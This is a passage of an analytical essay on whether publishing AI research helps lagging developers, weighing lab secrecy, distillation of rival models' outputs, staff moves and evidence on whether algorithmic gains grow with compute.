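Leading labs act as if rivals would gain from their papers. Google DeepMind introduced its six-month embargo to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, according to a Financial Times report recounted in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The Next Web reported in *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

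Younger companies publish little as well. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team looked at all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and all 317 together led about one in a thousand of the AI papers of 2025, according to (Roughly) Daily. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, and Xu reports that only eight had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work, so it understates how much they disclose. It also can't distinguish companies that withhold their results from companies with nothing to publish.

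This is decent evidence of what the leaders believe, but weaker evidence that the gains would go to lagging developers, because the rivals a leading lab fears most are often other leading labs. Dean's complaint was about OpenAI, which by 2023 was ahead of Google. Some of the secrecy is also unrelated to methods. DeepMind's rules, for example, made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products.

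Withholding research has not kept Google in front either. Fortune (2026) reported that its Gemini 3 model outperformed all rivals in late 2025, but that by August 2026 Google's models could no longer compete with the best American ones and were behind some open Chinese models. Too much else changed in those months to tell whether the embargo helped or hurt Google.

Followers publish a lot, which is odd if publishing gives away their advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that many Chinese firms release their weights together with detailed technical reports. Lohn (2026) offered a possible explanation in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission. He said American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is trying to maximise the reach of its models. A developer that wants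 wide adoption may accept a bigger gap in effective compute in exchange for more users. It may also suspect that the leaders already know its methods, in which case publishing them would not put it further behind.

### Safety researchers who want to withhold

Some people who work on AI safety urge secrecy for other reasons. Far more people are trying to make AI more capable than are trying to make it safe, and they have more money and hardware, so an insight that both groups can use will probably speed up capabilities more. Safety work may also need more years of sequential work, so it loses more when the whole field speeds up. Nobody can recall a paper once it is published.

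The strictest of these researchers would keep almost all their work, including research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), within a circle of trusted colleagues. Others would show the riskier results to a small group first and publish the rest. Some evidence supports their concern. Anthropic's interpretability research on "induction heads", a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, was the main motivation for two papers on improving models.

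Opponents within the same community think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that most papers advance nothing, and that an unproven idea from an outsider is unlikely to persuade a busy lab. They also argue that secrecy deprives safety researchers of criticism and new recruits, and makes them afraid to think about how capable systems work. Both sides could be right about the typical paper and still disagree about policy, because very few papers, such as the Transformer paper, account for most of the help or harm.

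These arguments support the marginal reasoning but not necessarily the conclusion that followers gain. A small safety group with an insight and few chips is itself a follower, and when it publishes, the reader it fears is often a company such as OpenAI. When safety researchers do worry about followers, they usually worry about the race that Bostrom described. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very advanced AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

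### Rediscovery and know-how

Followers often find the same methods themselves, in which case a paper only saves them time. The value of that time depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a follower gets each of the leader's methods after a fixed delay, through rediscovery or a late paper, and its own discoveries add nothing beyond these. If methods improve at Aschenbrenner's rate of 3.2-fold a year, the leader's methods are worth about 1.8 times the follower's with a six-month delay, and ten times with a two-year delay.

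| Delay before the follower has each method | Leader's advantage with ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 |
| Six months | 18 to 1 |
| Two years | 100 to 1 |

DeepMind's embargo would therefore be worth a factor of 1.8 against a rival that could not find the methods sooner. At Epoch AI's broader best guess of tenfold a year, six months would be worth a factor of about three. Both are smaller than the tenfold difference in hardware. The marginal argument is strongest for ideas that others would take years to find, and nobody knows in advance which ideas those are.

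To rediscover a method, a follower also has to run the failed experiments that a paper would have let it skip. Brookings credits Chinese labs with genuine innovations that American researchers recognise, so some followers evidently have the resources to do so. That is weak evidence that a university group with a thousandth of the leader's compute could do the same.

The other reply is that a paper leaves out the know-how needed to make a method work. Lohn compares stolen blueprints with the skill of the engineers who use them. A company with the designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience. If a method gives the leader a threefold gain but a follower without the know-how gets only a twofold gain, publication cuts the leader's advantage from 30 to 1 only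 as far as 15 to 1.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI secrets are easier to pass on than that. He likens them to the strategies of quantitative trading firms, whose staff told him they could give away their firm's whole edge in an hour's conversation. The ByteDance team's trouble with GRPO suggests that both he and Lohn are partly right. With DeepSeek's published algorithm, the team fell 17 points short, which is consistent with the know-how argument. Yet each fix could be explained in a sentence or two. The team needed time, skill and computing power to find the fixes, and a compute-poor group would have had less of all three.

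Know-how may also become easier to copy. Companies are writing down how their staff work so that AI agents can take over some of the tasks. Lohn warns that this puts experience that was once only in engineers' heads into files that can be stolen.

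## The view that publication matters less than data, model outputs and staff

A leading lab can leave its methods unpublished and still sell its models' answers to anyone with an account. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that followers catch up by copying what is in those answers. He thinks AI models have improved mainly because developers train them on more and better data, much of it made to order. Companies such as Mercor and Surge hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

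A rival can recover much of that data by querying the finished model through its API, the interface that lets customers' programs use it. The rival can't learn the training settings or small changes to the architecture this way. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and Patel takes this as a sign that progress comes from data, because catching up would be harder if it depended on training tricks.

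Followers would stay close if data mattered most and leaked through APIs, but also if methods mattered most and leaked through papers, so their closeness doesn't show which matters more. Rivals can't see a training trick in a model's answers, but they can read about it in a paper, hear about it from a new colleague or work it out themselves. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires measuring how much data and methods each contribute.

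### How much of the progress came from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025), who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks a large part of the second category is better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI also suspects that most software progress might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer.

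*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces all but a factor of about three of the estimated efficiency gain to particular algorithms, which seems to count against this view. But it measures efficiency by how well models predict text. In the discussion of Beren's post, a co-author of the paper said that this differs from performance on tasks, and that the study made no claim about what drives capabilities more broadly. Choosing data to make a model good at exams may improve its exam scores a lot and its text prediction very little.

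Beren proposed settling the matter by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, and would have bet heavily on the data. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a small experiment of this kind on Patel's website, Dwarkesh.

The study used one published model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the research institute Ai2's OLMo-2. Changes between them include better optimisers and better ways of tracking word order. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on broad scrapes of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

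Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and corpus, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and amount of text. They couldn't fairly compare prediction error across models trained on different texts, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They calculated compute multipliers from the scores.

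| What changed | 2019 version | 2025 version | Multiplier at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.24x |
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51x |

Data thus brought more than three times the gain that recipes did. Together, the 2025 recipe and corpus improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying their separate gains would give. The separate gains can't simply be multiplied because, although the effects of recipe and data on the test score mostly add up, a point of score isn't worth a fixed amount of compute.

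The researchers acknowledge that their experiment was small. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 400,000 times the experiment's largest compute budget. Clean data helps small models a lot because they have little capacity, but a large model can learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

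Patel and Han also think a compute multiplier doesn't capture the main value of model research, which was to make bigger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Many of the best-known innovations address these problems. FlashAttention, for example, makes the attention calculation run faster on chips. Such problems rarely arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment measures little or none of the benefit of the methods that solve them. Only a developer with a lot of compute can fully use those methods.

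The choice of test matters too. Models trained on The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The paper suggests that such material may do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions written in ordinary web English. The two corpora might have ranked differently on a test of legal reasoning.

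Every corpus in the experiment was public, and so were the filtering techniques. A university can download UltraFineWeb as easily as it can copy OLMo-2's settings. The 12-fold gain therefore came from openness as much as the 3.7-fold gain did, so the result can't show that openness is unimportant. If anything, it suggests that sharing data and cleaning methods helps small developers more than sharing architectures does. Training data is among the things companies disclose least.

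The experiment also leaves out the data that Patel's June essay was mostly about. Most of its corpora are selections from the same public web scrape, and none of its comparisons tests expert-written answers, AI-written data or reinforcement learning. Patel's claim about what followers get through APIs therefore needs other evidence.

### What distillation passes on

That evidence has to come from distillation. In the original version, which Google researchers developed in 2015, a smaller "student" model learns to match all the probabilities a "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. Companies don't usually show customers those probabilities, so a developer distilling a rival's model normally collects its written answers and trains on them as it would on any other text. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University,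 explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that leading companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

According to Toner, distillation can't reproduce a whole model, but it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of building one. The most expensive thing it replaces may be human labour. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that Western labs distil from people by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs, in Beren's account, then distil from the Western models and from one another, because this is much cheaper than managing experts and nearly as good. Beren's lab, Zyphra, does the same, so Beren knows the practice at first hand but also has an interest in defending it.

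Distillation also replaces hardware. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls it a shortcut to more compute in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A developer with enough chips can generate training data on its own. One that has money but can't get chips can pay to generate the data with another company's model, a little at a time and without committing to a large cluster.

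Keeping a method secret only partly prevents followers from benefiting from it. If a leader uses a private method to train a better model, a follower can gain some of the improvement by training on that model's answers, without learning the method. But the follower needs more answers when the next model appears, whereas it could apply a published method to all its later models.

### How much compute distillation saves

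DeepSeek gave an unusually clear demonstration of this when it used R1 to train models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The training used about 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, which is very little by the standards of language-model training. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compiled the scores below. MATH and the AIME contest consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

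| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, but it keeps little more than a third on AIME, and on GPQA it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold judging by GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more judging by MATH. He distrusts the estimate because it depends so much on the test, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

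For a broader range of skills, he cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other techniques besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are another clue. They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse when a task requires a lot of factual knowledge.

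Using fewer tokens and using fewer parameters are different savings, and Ho admits that it's unclear how either converts into compute. His weak guess is that distillation saves a compute-poor lab several-fold but not tenfold. In the running example, where the leader is ten times ahead, a threefold saving would cut the ratio to 3.3 to 1, and a sixfold saving to 1.7 to 1. A published method could not narrow the ratio this way if the leader already had it or adopted it too.

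*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a further reason to think distillation suits poorer developers. In a large controlled study, distillation beat ordinary training only when the compute or data used for it stayed below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A compute-poor developer is likely to meet both conditions, because it has few resources and someone else has already trained the teacher. The exact thresholds may not apply to a developer that sees only a model's written answers.

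Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a bigger one, also produces models that are cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the improvement in running efficiency, about threefold a year, to distillation.

### Why copied answers aren't enough

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. A rival model's answers can't replace those attempts. Beren thinks such answers mainly help the model solve enough problems to start learning, and that they aren't strictly necessary even for that. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the results were a bit odd.

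According to Beren, the usual bottlenecks for developers are making varied tasks that are hard to cheat on and keeping the training system working properly. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, similarly expects distillation to help most when a lab moves into an unfamiliar field such as advanced physics. The lab then has a great deal left to do. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning.

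A follower may take its first training examples from a rival's model and its reinforcement learning algorithm from a paper, such as DeepSeek's on GRPO. It would be worse off without either, which weakens the contrast between model outputs and papers.

Ho notes that leaders could also keep their strongest models to themselves. That would hurt followers less than one might expect if Lambert is right that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Builders of open models have struggled to update their recipes to use the newest models as teachers, and a smaller one sometimes works better. A model trained on another model's outputs can also overtake it. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside the company.

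### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic, which has long campaigned for export controls on chips, concluded that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that the controls therefore work better than they seem to.

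Interconnects called DeepSeek's share of the exchanges negligible. Lambert estimated that the other two labs could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which would be enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He still doubted that this was crucial to their success. But the number of exchanges is a crude guide to their value, since DeepSeek's 150,000 would equal nearly a fifth of the number of examples it used to teach the Qwen models to reason.

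The White House made a similar accusation in April, when it alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of how the six develop models. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

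The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies valued the answers, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without them. The agencies may know more than they published, but some of the details they did publish are puzzling. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later updates. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert, writing before the advisory, thought that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect on that model.

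Toner had told the Senate in April that public information didn't make clear how much distillation had helped. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow so quickly, and warned against assuming that their advances rest solely on theft. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) pointed instead to ways of calculating attention that use less compute, which Chinese labs developed because they were short of it, though both explanations could apply to the same model.

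China rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level science and technological self-reliance", according to Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was "a common practice" that US companies also use, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but said the technique was widespread in both countries. Distillation is widespread in both countries, but that doesn't answer the complaint that these companies broke the terms under which they got access.

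If the US managed to cut off access, the followers with the fewest resources would probably suffer most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for companies such as ByteDance, which has its own enormous store of video. Beren expects China could build an industry of paid experts fairly quickly.

American developers learn from Chinese models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. This was legal because Kimi is an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models this way.

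### Staff who take methods with them

A developer can get a rival's unpublished methods by hiring its researchers. Toner observes that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads to new employers and other countries. If a method would reach rivals this way within months, a lab gains only those months by not publishing it.

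Some employees take documents as well. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. Much of it concerned Google's AI chips. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to anyone who can't get a leading-edge factory to make the chips.

Lagging developers don't clearly gain more than the leaders from ordinary job moves. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but many others leave universities for large AI companies. According to Epoch AI, few of the Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions leave them later.

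## Do methods give larger gains at larger scale?

However a follower learns a method, its value may depend on how much compute the follower has. Sharing a method widens the gap between leading labs and followers only if the method multiplies effective compute by a larger factor at larger scale. If that factor shrinks with scale, sharing favours small developers.

### What a growing multiplier does to the gap

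Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by (C/10^23)^0.2, where C is the developer's training compute. The multiplier is 1 at 10^23 FLOP and grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in C. The table compares this method with one that triples effective compute at every scale.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, scale-invariant method | Growing multiplier | Effective compute, growing method |
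|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Follower | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| University group | 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.0 | 10^23 |

With the growing method, the leader is about 16 times ahead of the follower instead of ten, and 4,000 times ahead of the university group, which gains nothing from the method. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower's lag increases from 12 months to a little over 14.

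This assumes that nobody had the method before. If the leader has been using it privately, it is 40 times ahead of the follower, and publication cuts that to 16. A leader's paper therefore still helps followers when the multiplier grows with compute, but it can't reduce the gap to the tenfold difference in hardware. A follower that publishes such a method goes from 4 times behind to 16 times behind, so it falls further behind than it would by publishing a scale-invariant one.

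### The puzzle of the 22,000-fold gain

The main evidence on whether real multipliers grow with scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by a team based mainly at MIT, which has since revised it. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho had analysed hundreds of past language models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Nobody had shown which algorithms were responsible, so the MIT-based team set out to identify them.

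The team first ran ablations on a tiny modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

| Newer component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Schedule for changing the size of adjustments during training | under 1.05 |
| SwiGLU activation function (part of the calculation in each layer) instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
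| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the newer components gives a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured loss from reverting all four at once was only 1.33x. When the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is included, multiplication predicts 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

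Papers by other researchers suggest a further 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each word), 3x from better data, and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the earlier gains, these multiply to about 76x, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

### Two changes that grow with compute

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the Transformer's advantage changes with compute. An LSTM has to read a passage one token at a time, but a Transformer can process all the tokens at once during training. For each architecture, the team fitted a curve to the loss L, subtracting 1.9 for the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable:

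- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2017, when Google published the Transformer, gives a multiplier of about 77.

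The refinements made since 2017 seem to give about the same gain at any scale. A "Retro" Transformer, with the four older components put back, had an exponent of 0.089. Taken literally, the difference from 0.093 would turn a tenfold gap into an elevenfold one, but the team treats these refinements as scale-invariant.

The second gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers split a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured bigger models over more text. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

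The MIT team calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule if Chinchilla's formula is correct. Their equation gives these multipliers for switching:

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

A university with 10^20 FLOP of compute could read the Chinchilla paper as easily as OpenAI could, but it had little to gain from it. The paper also helped only developers who had been following the wrong scaling rule, and the team concedes that nobody knows which rule many of the models followed.

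For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team gets a 352x gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7x from switching to Chinchilla's rule, and 2.6x from the scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360x. Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%.

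That still falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, up from about three in an earlier version of the paper. The team suggests that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations may have brought only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law alone would give a 32-fold gain in ten years. The team concludes that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

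### The choice of baseline

A growing multiplier can make algorithms appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. The MIT team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the multiplier for the same models relative to ordinary Transformers is always 2, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

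How far the Transformer widened the gap between developers also depends on the baseline. If one of two developers using Transformers has ten times the other's compute, the fitted exponents imply that matching the larger developer's results with LSTMs would take about 24 times as much compute as matching the smaller one's. Measured in Transformer compute, the two are still ten times apart. Both figures are correct, but developers today choose between kinds of Transformer, so the factor of 24 describes what happened after 2017 better than it describes current competition.

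Comparing the models' losses avoids the choice of baseline. Ten times the compute lowers the removable loss by 14% with LSTMs and by 19% with Transformers, so the relative advantage of the developer with more compute grew. But if the curves are extrapolated to developers with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, the absolute difference in loss shrinks slightly, from 0.22 with LSTMs to 0.19 with Transformers, because Transformers leave both developers with less removable loss.

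### Sorting methods into two classes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations by how much they depend on scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but has little effect, or even does harm, at low compute.

They first estimated each method's gain from published results. In the original Transformer paper, for example, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated as well as an older kind of model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 20 times as much compute. They then tested five of the methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

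| Method | Class | Multiplier from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
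| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (saves time, not operations) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A multiplier below 1 means that the method reduced compute efficiency. Sparse attention and multi-query attention reduced it in the smaller model and left it roughly unchanged in the larger one, as expected from the classification.

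The compute-independent methods fit their label less well, because their combined multiplier fell from about 3.5 to 1.8 as the model roughly doubled in size. If a small developer got 3.5x from a set of shared methods and one with ten times its compute got only 1.8x, sharing them would cut the gap in effective compute from tenfold to about fivefold. Two model sizes are far too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 training steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full run of the standard model. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that methods that work at every scale give equal gains at all of them.

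The multiplier of 0.96 reported for sparse attention in the larger model also seems inconsistent with the study's own definition. A method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps should have a multiplier of at least 1, and sparse attention reached a clearly lower loss than the baseline (3.42 versus 3.54). Sparse attention may already have been helping at 110 million parameters, which would strengthen the case for calling it compute-dependent.

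In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, estimates that compute-dependent advances produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. But Josephson notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the group could find were the Transformer and some of its derivatives. So the results of this study and the MIT one both depend largely on the Transformer.

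### A long extrapolation from small models

The largest Transformer in the MIT scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate "heroically" over about five orders of magnitude. A multiplier that grows between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP may not keep growing at the same rate up to 10^22.

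The 3,360x total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the true difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves must still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17x to 2,160,000x. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these variants, so I trust the 88% share more than the total, though not to within a few percentage points.

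Researchers may also have tuned the LSTM less well than the Transformer. They spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and the MIT team admits that an exhaustive search for better LSTM settings could narrow the difference. Similarly, researchers long thought the optimiser SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

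Ho now says that the 2024 study behind the 22,000x estimate wrongly assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this bias might lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude. If the true gain was nearer 2,200x, the reconstruction of 3,360x would be too high instead of too low. The rough agreement between 3,360x and 22,000x is therefore weak support for either figure.

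Data on full-sized models can't yet settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues had to assume this rate is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test it.

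If newer recipes made compute more valuable, capability should rise more steeply with compute in newer families of models. In Ho and colleagues' figures for Meta's Llama models, the slope was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The fall to 0.12 is the opposite of what a growing multiplier would produce, but each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that last figure.

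The MIT reconstruction also stops in 2023 and measures only text prediction. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

The MIT team counted mixture-of-experts as a scale-invariant gain of 2x. In August 2026, Forethought argued that this is probably too low, citing two papers that both found that the gain over ordinary models keeps growing with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, and the larger one is for the smaller compute budget. Reclassifying the MIT team's 2x gain as scale-dependent, even without increasing it, would raise the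 scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

Counting operations may even understate how much mixture-of-experts favours large developers. The model uses only a few of its experts for each word, but the developer needs enough memory for all of them and fast connections between the chips that hold them. Sanderson and colleagues give this as one reason they class the method as compute-dependent.

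Nobody has published a curve showing how the multiplier from a reinforcement learning method changes with compute. Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain but thinks it rather likely that the multiplier depends strongly on scale. Training can't reward a model until it solves some problems, and small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. Ho also cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

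A threshold like this matters less to a compute-poor developer than a pretraining gain that grew with scale would, because the threshold applies to the size of the starting model. A university can start from released weights, as the ByteDance team did, if it has enough compute for the reinforcement learning.

Some methods lose value as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Patel and Han raised the same possibility about their own data experiment. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

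### Did the field choose methods that suit large models?

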